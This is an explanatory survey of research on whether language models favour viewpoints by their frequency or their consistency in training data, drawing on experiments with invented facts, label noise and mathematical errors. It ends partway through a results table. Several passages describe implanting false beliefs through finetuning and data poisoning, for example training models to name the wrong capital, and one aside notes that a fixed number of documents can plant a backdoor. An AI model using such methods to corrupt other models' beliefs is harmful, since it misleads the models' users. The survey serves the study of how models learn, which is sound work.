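# Consistency and Frequency of Viewpoints in Language-Model Training Data

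## What frequency, consistency and connectedness mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents whose writers disagree on many subjects. The trained model still tends to favor one answer to many questions, and researchers want to know which features of the documents determine which answer it favors. The obvious candidate is frequency, or how often a viewpoint appears. Another is consistency, or whether the statements that make up the viewpoint fit together. A viewpoint might also gain from connectedness, the range of other subjects it touches. "Viewpoint" here means any claim, opinion or value that some documents express and others may contradict. A contested claim is one that other documents do contradict.

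Suppose 1,000 documents in the training data take a side on the twice-yearly clock change. In 700 of them, mostly passing remarks, the writers want to abolish it but disagree about what should replace it: 280 want permanent summer time, 240 want permanent winter time, and 180 want the clocks set permanently halfway between the two. Their reasons also conflict. Some complain that the change wastes electricity, while others concede that it saves electricity but complain about its effect on sleep. The other 300 documents are essays defending the clock change. They all give the same reason, that it keeps sunrise close to the start of the working day, and their points about schools or farms follow from it. If the model followed the majority, it would favour abolishing the change. But if training favours patterns over scattered remarks, the 300 essays could influence the model's answer out of proportion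 to their number.

### What the training loss predicts

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the text so far).

A token probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and 0.01 gives 4.6. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the passage's probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and the loss formula has no term for truth or coherence.

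Suppose that 100 places in the data have the same preceding text, or differ only in ways that the model cannot use. Seventy continue with A and thirty with B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at q = 0.9, and 1.389 at q = 0.99. The minimum is 0.611, at exactly q = 0.7, where the derivative is zero (0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q)). Raising q above 0.7 increases the average loss because the loss on the thirty Bs rises faster than the loss on the seventy As falls.

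In this outcome, called frequency matching, the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples. The result holds in general. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state as a proposition in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that a model minimises the loss only by predicting the true distribution of next words for every context that occurs in the corpus. They add that no real model can be expected to reach this minimum.

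The proposition covers only contexts that occur in the training data. A user's question about the clocks probably never occurred there in its exact wording, so the model's answer depends on how it generalises. Consistency and connectedness could therefore matter a great deal even for a model that matched frequencies perfectly on its training text.

Real contexts also differ in ways that a model can use. If the 300 essays ran in newspapers and the 700 remarks sat in comment threads, a model would get the lowest loss by defending the clock change in newspaper prose and attacking it in comment-thread prose. It need not lean one way overall. A commenter in an early forum discussion, *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, wrote that a web corpus is inconsistent and that choosing by context is built into the model's attention mechanism. Researchers use the word persona for a kind of author or character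 whose manner and opinions a model has learned to reproduce. Much of what looks like a model's opinion may depend on which persona the prompt calls up.

A consistent minority view can be a frequency-matching model's most likely answer only because the majority is divided among alternatives. Asked "Should we scrap the clock change?", such a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. But when the question is "What should we do with the clocks?", its most likely answer is to keep changing them, at 0.30, ahead of permanent summer time at 0.28. For this reason Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, scores correct arithmetic against all possible errors added together, a scale on which pure frequency matching gives exactly 0.500.

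### Count, share, and how a viewpoint hangs together

"Frequency" can mean a count or a share. The count of a viewpoint is the number of documents (or tokens) that express it, which is 300 essays in the clock-change example. The share is that count divided by a total, so it depends on which total is used. The essays make up 30% of the documents about the clock change, and this is the share that frequency matching concerns. If each essay runs to 1,000 tokens and the whole corpus to 5.9 trillion, the essays make up about one part in twenty million of the training data.

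Outsiders can rarely work out either share for a real model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers disclose about pretraining and found that 37 of 41 entries gave the size of the data, but only three adequately described its composition by domain.

A viewpoint is internally consistent to the degree that its statements follow one pattern, so that some of them can be used to predict the others. Someone who had read 200 of the essays could guess the next one's position on school start times, but nobody could do that with the 700 remarks. A false viewpoint can be as consistent as a true one.

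A viewpoint's connectedness is the number of different subjects, document types and consequences that the data link it to. The defence of the clock change would be well connected if it also appeared in a railway manual, a paediatrician's column and a guide to dairy farming. If it appeared only in three hundred near-identical pamphlets, it would be just as consistent but hardly connected.

Internal consistency is different from agreement with the majority, which is a relation between a viewpoint and everybody else's documents. The 300 essays agree with one another but disagree with most of what the corpus contains on the subject. Majority agreement may have its own effect. *Formality is Favored* found that models tend to prefer text whose features signal consistency with most of the data. In ordinary web text, all of these properties tend to occur together, because a popular view is usually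 also a connected one. An experimenter has to build data specifically to separate them.

### The stages of training

A viewpoint's share of the data also depends on the stage of training. Pretraining is the main training on general text. Midtraining is a later, shorter stage on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training covers the final stages that make the model an assistant.

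Pretraining uses far more data than midtraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by a short stage on long documents. A million tokens on one viewpoint would therefore make up a share 59 times larger in midtraining than in pretraining. The ratio varies between models. Some of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) get about 22 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.9 trillion of midtraining, so the share would be about 12 times larger.

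Post-training for Olmo 3 begins with supervised finetuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that supervised finetuning has the same loss as pretraining, so it also pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. The same is true of synthetic document finetuning, a research technique that continues training on model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so the argument for frequency matching does not apply to it.

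Calibration gives some indirect evidence on this. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibration. If scaling a model's high probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. The paper cites GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. One answer can be worded many ways, so a model calibrated on tokens may not be calibrated on meanings, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of calibration in base models, which have had no post-training. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer each broke the calibration on meanings. In *Large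 Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%.

All of this concerns questions with right answers. It makes frequency matching a sensible baseline for base models and a less reliable one for assistants, but it does not establish that a base model reproduces a 70/30 split of opinion. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that assigned equal probability to every string would pass their calibration test without knowing any language.

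### What counts as having learned a viewpoint

Researchers measure learning at several levels. They can check the probability that a model gives to a sentence from the training data, or ask it a direct question. They can test whether the claim affects its reasoning, as Anthropic did by implanting a false oven temperature for cakes and then asking for a bakery's maintenance budget. They can also watch what the model does in a new situation. Most people care about a disposition, a tendency to answer or act in a certain way across many prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. "Belief" usually means only such a disposition. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) defines believing a fact as behaving as if one believed it.

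Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) shows this for the lowest step, using a dataset of biographies. A model can reproduce a biography word for word and still be unable to answer questions about the person in it.

Predicting a model's decisions from its answers can be just as unreliable. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each target fact. They did not plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. After training, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed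 rule picked whichever of eight cities best fitted the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models with matched training on true statements.

Part of that gap comes from the rules of the game, which correct any single wrong answer. But the gap exists before any correction. On one question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, against 27–29% for models with truthful training. A direct question can also miss damage as well as exaggerate it. With 500 false statements per target, the same model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those facts, which seemed undamaged, accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice flipped from the true capital to the false one.

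Those results are about facts. For action, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model navigate a small grid and found that its internal activations often carried task information that its moves did not reflect. In a few cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. For values, *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the preferences models state often diverge from what they choose. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten leading models book excursions for users who never mentioned animals. Random picking would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time and the worst two 19%. When the system prompt described the travel company as one that cares about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77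 percentage points. The low scores partly reflect the design, since the harmful excursion was always the closest match to the request, but the rise is harder to explain that way. Whatever these models had learned about animal welfare affected their bookings far more when the prompt raised the subject.

Learning sometimes spreads further than the training text would suggest. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models only on brief reactions to everyday events, written from a single belief about oneself. The models then chose that belief more often in questions about coping and about the causes of events, which the training had not covered. So a result at one level, whether null or positive, is weak evidence about another.

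### Consistent data and consistent answers

Several well-known "consistency" benchmarks measure the consistency of a model's answers. Internal consistency is a property of the training documents, and neither kind guarantees the other. Researchers working with Ai2's Olmo models, for instance, found that a model is more likely to accept a fact as true when the sentence starts with a common name and ends with a rare one than when the order is reversed. They traced this effect to how often the names occur in the pretraining data, so it can occur even when the documents don't contradict each other.

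The benchmarks also define consistency differently. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, question formats and translations, and found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones. For multiple-choice questions, however, their measure compares probability distributions. A model that gave 0.7 to "scrap it" and 0.3 to "keep it" under every paraphrase would get a perfect score, even though two answers sampled from it would conflict 42% of the time. A model that only matches how often each view appears in its training data can therefore score as well as one that always gives the same answer.

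In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) used a harsher test. They took about 115,000 disputes from Wikipedia and asked each model to explain why it believes one side, then why it believes the other. A model that argues both cases scores low, and one that refuses both requests scores high. Claude models scored up to 69 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 25. The base version of GLM-4.5-Air scored 7, the lowest of the 21 models. A model that continued each prompt as the sort of person who would have written it would score about that low. Larger models do better on some checks of this kind. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), their answers to related questions agreed more often. But none of these tests shows how consistent the training data are, because a model can score high or low whether the data are full of contradictions or contain none.

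## What repetition alone teaches a model

Even when all the documents that mention a fact, such as a poet's birthplace, agree on it, a model may fail to learn it. The chance of failure depends heavily on how many documents contain the fact.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this with thousands of trivia questions. For each question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. These counts are rough, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% were partly relevant.

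People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained two versions of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, the second without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed. It hardly changed on those for which only a few had been removed, because neither version could answer them.

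Newer models show the same pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy was 0.74–0.88 when writing about popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for obscure entities to 0.39 for popular ones, although Llama 4 Scout's recall was below 0.10 at every level of popularity. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an entity's prominence helped models much more with its name than with its founding date, which suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

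### Learning and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a single document in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo-7B from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each appearance, the log probability of the passage's facts jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The model learned a fact when these small gains accumulated faster than they faded.

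The fading followed a simple curve. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak, the fraction of the gain that the model kept fell by about

a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For exact copies at the middle checkpoint, a was 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its peak gain with each tenfold increase in elapsed steps. If that trend continued, nothing would remain after about 100 billion tokens, and the model's knowledge of a fact would never build up if its mentions were further apart than that. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced mentions just to keep pace with forgetting. This is a long extrapolation, since the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, and they expect the real threshold to vary with the kind of fact.

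Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures directly by training small models from scratch on a billion tokens, mostly web text, in which the biographies of invented people appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. When they trained with 4-bit arithmetic, the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures for the same recall, although their loss on web text was only about 2% higher.

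Language matters far more. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, but only in the language of the documents. When a small English–Arabic model was questioned in one language, a document in the other language counted as only 0.9% of a document in the same language. For questions in English, about 110 Arabic documents were therefore equivalent to one English document. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was still only 5.9%. The researchers then trained a model on two copies of English that shared no tokens and found no transfer between them. A count that combines languages can therefore badly overstate a model's effective exposure to a claim.

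A model's capacity also limits what it can learn from repetition. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies and calculated how much information the models must have stored to predict the text as well as they did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

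Other text in the corpus reduced that capacity. When seven eighths of the tokens were "junk", models stored a twentieth as much of the useful material after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than models that had seen each fact 100 times without junk. But putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The useful text's small share of the corpus evidently limits storage less when the model can distinguish that text from the junk.

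### Shares too small to learn from

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of fact-filled text may teach a model almost nothing. They mixed invented biographies with web text in varying proportions. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, with four times as many biographies to learn, had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and 80% accuracy at 40%.

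Longer training did not help much. With the share at 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, enough for each biography to appear about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero.

This seems to contradict Lu and Zhang, whose models learned from 100 exposures or fewer. The two results fit together better as rates. Three thousand exposures in 512 billion tokens is about six per billion, whereas Lu and Zhang packed their 10 to 100 exposures into a single billion. The experiments differ in other ways too, but for facts the rate seems to matter more than the count. (Backdoors may be different, since a roughly fixed number of documents can be enough to plant one.)

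Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model can store only so many bits, so it reaches the lowest loss by using each bit where it reduces loss most. If biographies make up a share r of the data and each fact appears with probability p within them, a bit used to store these facts lowers the overall loss by r × p. This reduction is the same for every fact because all of them are equally common.

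Web text offers diminishing returns. The first bits capture patterns that occur everywhere, and later bits capture rarer ones. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants, then the next bit spent there lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1). The facts are worth storing only when

r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1).

Below that threshold, the best possible model does not learn the biographies, even if it has the capacity to store them all. Slightly above it, learning them becomes the best use of any additional capacity. Larger models have lower thresholds because they gain less from learning more of the web text.

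The argument also predicts that the threshold frequency for a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. Gu and colleagues estimated the exponent as 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured it as 1.152 in their experiment with biographies. At the measured value, doubling a model's size cuts the necessary frequency by slightly more than half. They found a similar decline with size in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

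The experiments also confirmed a stranger prediction, that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept a random half, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37%, but it stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%.

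The theory describes an ideal learner that has trained for long enough, and real corpora mix facts of many kinds and frequencies. Gu and colleagues therefore expect the sudden jump to blur in practice, though thresholds should still apply to individual facts. They also saw the same kind of jump for a procedure, when they varied the share of examples that show how to calculate the slope of a line.

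### Frequency as a shortcut

Before a model knows individual facts, it learns which answers are common. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this with invented biographies. Their models quickly learned how often each birthplace or employer occurred overall, then stopped improving for a while before learning which ones belonged to each person. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Making some people appear much more often than others shortened it, but the models then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly.

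A model in this early state can use frequency to answer questions unrelated to it. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France comes up about three times as often in the training corpus. They trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text plus varying amounts of correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the models' choices from how often each name had appeared so far, the order of the names in the question, and the true values.

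Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name appeared more often in their training data. This preference peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, whether comparison sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the data. After that, the models at 0% and 0.01% settled on choosing by position in the question and never learned to compare areas. At 0.1%, they chose by position for a shorter time and began to compare areas after about 2,500 steps. At 1%, they went straight from choosing by frequency to comparing areas.

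Models drop the frequency shortcut even when they never learn the right answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that each strategy is harder to learn than the one before it but eventually lowers the loss more, and they leave the mechanism to future work. Judging by their figures, dropping the shortcut can make answers worse. Writers mention larger countries more often (correlation 0.62), so always choosing the more familiar name would beat chance when the question asks for the larger country. Always choosing by position would score exactly 50%, because they asked about every pair in both orders.

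The strength of the shortcut depended on how unevenly the names occurred. When the researchers selected text in which countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. The researchers acknowledge that selecting text in this way also changes its subject matter. With ordinary text, some of the bias lasted, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

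The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text without added comparisons. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. In eight of those, the model had to choose the smaller item, so the more common name was usually wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare country areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about a trillion, and the two smaller models never did.

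### When the documents disagree

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the share of documents on each side of contested facts while continuing the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It used 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as that the tiger is. The training text contained only statements of these facts or their false alternatives, written as encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

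The researchers measured belief as a preference between the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

A positive ΔLL means that the model prefers the truth. Churina and colleagues also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous, and tracked the preference from layer to layer. If every fact had the same split of true and false versions, a model that matched frequencies would have a ΔLL equal to the logarithm of the ratio of true to false versions. The last column of the table gives this prediction for comparison with the preferences they found in the late layers.

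| False share of the training text | False answers | Average late-layer preference for the truth | Frequency matching predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for training data with 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results support that figure only from 90% upwards. Ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so as the share of false text rose, false answers mostly replaced true ones.

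The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact shape is uncertain. Average preferences are more extreme than frequency matching predicts, as if the models amplified the majority answer. Yet at an even split, the average leans towards the false answer even though fewer than a third of the written answers are false. Results varied widely between questions, and a few strong reversals can pull an average below zero. Preferences also tended to flip abruptly after long stretches without change, so a gradual rise in the overall rate can hide sudden shifts on individual facts.

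When a model sees a statement may matter as much as the statement's share of the training data. The models' original pretraining data presumably included facts like these many times. A few million tokens of new text would barely change the share of true statements across all their training, but when the new text was entirely false, the models' preferences shifted after about 1,000 steps of 1,024 tokens each. Recent exposure seems to have outweighed a much longer history, consistent with the forgetting curves of Chang and colleagues. Churina and colleagues also report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which suggests that familiarity did not protect a fact, although they did not count how often either kind appeared in the original data.

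The training may also have damaged the models more generally. Early in training, models that gave a false answer could defend it with a fluent false explanation. Later they kept the answer, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on a commonsense benchmark fell sharply. Continued training without the false versions caused only a modest drop, so the narrowness of the text cannot fully explain the decline. Because the true and false shares always add up to 100%, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more false statements from the effect of fewer true ones.

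### Copies, rewordings and unrelated facts

Few of these experiments repeat a text exactly. The main biographies in *Physics of Language Models* use 50 sentence templates for each of six attributes, with the sentences in any order. This allows about 11 trillion versions of one person's biography, so 1,000 exposures almost never include the same text twice. Gu and colleagues and Lu and Zhang chose among five templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences. Gaber and colleagues used paraphrased documents, and the web pages that Kandpal and colleagues counted differ in wording and context. The curves from these studies show the effect of repeating a fact in varied text, so they may overstate the effect of repetition alone.

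Chang and colleagues compared exact copies of a fact with paraphrases. Copies raised the fact's probability more at first, even when the test reworded it, but the gain usually faded faster. By the end of the measurements, copies and paraphrases had produced similar improvements. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained on one repeated sentence were less accurate than models trained on varied examples on harder tests, which required applying a fact or combining it with others. The varied examples included questions and implications as well as restatements, so the advantage might come from added content as much as from wording. Repeating a claim across varied documents and subjects could have a further effect.

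The biographies also lack the connections between statements that a viewpoint has. A random process chose each person's birthplace and employer, so learning one fact doesn't help with the next, and the model must store each separately. By contrast, the points in the 300 essays defending the clock change follow from one idea. By the capacity argument, a model could store that idea once and lower its loss on all 300. A model might therefore learn a consistent viewpoint at a share of the training data too small for it to learn the same number of unrelated claims. Testing this requires an experiment that holds frequency constant and varies only how well the statements fit together.

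## Consistent and inconsistent errors at equal frequency

Krestnikov ran an experiment of this kind with school mathematics, training small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in both versions, so a model that only matched frequencies would assign correct answers half the probability in both.

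Models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct answers when the errors were random, and about 50% when the errors followed one rule. Inconsistency weakened the errors' influence only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reported a much bigger effect, but most of it came from the way that version compared answers.

### Two reasons to expect an effect

One argument treats training as a form of compression. With the help of a model's predictions, a program can encode a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a shorter encoding. Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle choose the explanation that minimises

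L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number it takes to describe the data once the model is known.

A rule for multiplying out brackets takes the same few bits to record whether it covers 50 problems or 5,000. Random errors follow no such rule, so each has to be recorded separately. If each of 5,000 problems could have any of 12 equally likely wrong answers, recording the errors takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, per problem, and about 17,900 bits in total. But a simple false rule takes no more bits than the correct one. By this argument, a model should favour correct answers over random errors, but not over the answers that a consistent false rule produces.

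The last step is weaker than it looks, because the space needed to store a rule doesn't determine how much probability its answers should get. If half the solutions are correct, a model still minimizes its loss on a new problem by giving the correct answer 50% probability and dividing the rest among the possible errors. It would give the correct answer more than 50% only if it fell short of that optimum, for instance by learning the errors less well than the rule. Krestnikov offers the argument as motivation for the experiments, not as a theorem about neural networks.

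The other argument is based on how training updates a network. An example's gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that example. Training adds up the gradients of many examples and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss. Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that similar examples have similar gradients, so a network learns fastest what many examples have in common.

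The squared length of a sum of n gradients is

‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖² = Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ · gⱼ (for all i ≠ j).

Suppose every gradient has length 1. If all n gradients point the same way, each product gᵢ · gⱼ is 1 and the sum of the gradients has length n. If they are unrelated, the products with i ≠ j are about zero and the sum has length about √n. A hundred examples of one rule therefore produce a combined gradient of length 100, while a hundred unrelated errors produce one of length about 10.

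Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, by shuffling the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the images. The network learned the correctly labelled images sooner than the mislabelled ones, but it eventually fit every wrong label too.

A network can eventually learn errors because each one keeps producing a gradient until the network fits it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) added up gradients over the whole training of another image classifier. Mislabelled images contributed nearly as much in total as correctly labelled ones, even when they made up only 1% of the data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that the errors' gradients are still too weak to disrupt the pattern that the correct examples share. A network may well learn that pattern first and the errors afterwards.

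Neither argument implies that correct answers have an advantage because they are true. A hundred errors that follow one rule can be described as briefly as a hundred correct answers, and their gradients are as similar to one another.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Researchers knew from image classifiers that networks can learn from data full of random errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) diluted MNIST with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A network trained on this data still correctly classified 91% of test images.

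The model learned the correct labels, which were still more common than any single wrong label even with a hundred random labels added for each correct one. There are only ten digits, so a random label is right a tenth of the time. Out of every 101 labels, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the nine wrong digits.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem with a matching limit. If errors fall evenly across K classes and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data. With ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which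 the correct label stops being the most common.

A network that learned how common each label was and chose the most common one would produce all of these results. Scattered errors are divided among several labels, so no single wrong label is as common as the correct one, and the network needs no preference for consistent data. The number of correct labels also mattered. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten noisy labels, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

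Something similar happens when transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn addition. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a small model that could already add shorter numbers was trained on 19-digit sums. It still performed well when 80% of the new answers were random numbers of the right length. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more damage than random answers. The model's own mistakes also did more damage than random answers at a similar level of accuracy.

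This result fits the idea that consistent errors are more harmful, but vote-splitting could also explain it. When 80% of the answers were random, the correct digit appeared in a given position about 28% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appeared there only about 8% of the time. Off-by-one errors take only two forms, so each form is more common.

Gibberish does even less harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2-sized models on web text mixed with random tokens. When 5% of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%, though they warn that performance on other tasks can still suffer. Random tokens don't come after the same words as real text, so they hardly compete with it as predictions, whereas a wrong answer follows the same question as the right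 one and competes with it directly.

### Why pairwise comparisons mislead

Vote-splitting also inflated Krestnikov's first results, which came from a pairwise test. The test pairs the correct solution to a problem with one wrong solution, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the correct solution.

Suppose that half of the solutions in a model's training data are correct and the other half are split equally among four errors. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error a probability of 0.125. The correct answer is four times as probable as any single error, so the model scores 100% when the correct answer is compared with one error at a time, even though its probabilities only reflect the frequencies in its data.

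In the main experiment, each problem had only one wrong solution in the training data. But a model that has not memorised that solution can't predict which random error occurred, so it divides its probability among all the possible errors. A single false rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem, so a frequency-matching model would assign 0.5 each to the correct answer and the false one, and would score about 50%. The pairwise test would therefore show a large difference between random and consistent errors even if the models matched frequencies perfectly in both cases.

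The later version of the paper uses an aggregate share instead:

share = p(correct) ÷ [p(correct) + the sum of p(error) over all possible errors].

In the example this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%, as it should be. Leaving out three of the four errors would give 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 80%.

The share is also an imperfect measure, because a model that is bad at mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers even if nobody has taught it any. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on similar data without false solutions. Their share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% with 86 million parameters and only 64.1% with 3.5 million. A share below 50% might therefore reflect poor mathematics, but poor mathematics can't push a share above 50%.

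Vote-splitting still affects the answers a model gives. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions to 500 problems, always taking the most likely next token. Models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with consistent errors got 35.6%. Frequency matching alone could produce such a gap, because when errors are random, a correct answer with half of the probability only has to be more likely than any single error. The essays on the clock change have the same advantage over their divided opponents.

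### Random errors against one false rule

The problems covered multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives, and each solution included the working. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. A model that had learned the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c would get 2x + 5, and it would make the same mistake whenever it expanded a bracket.

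Krestnikov also built a second corpus in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The table gives the results for the correct answer at four model sizes.

| Parameters | Solved twice, random errors: pairs won | Solved twice, random errors: share | Solved once, random errors: share | Solved once, one false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
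| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
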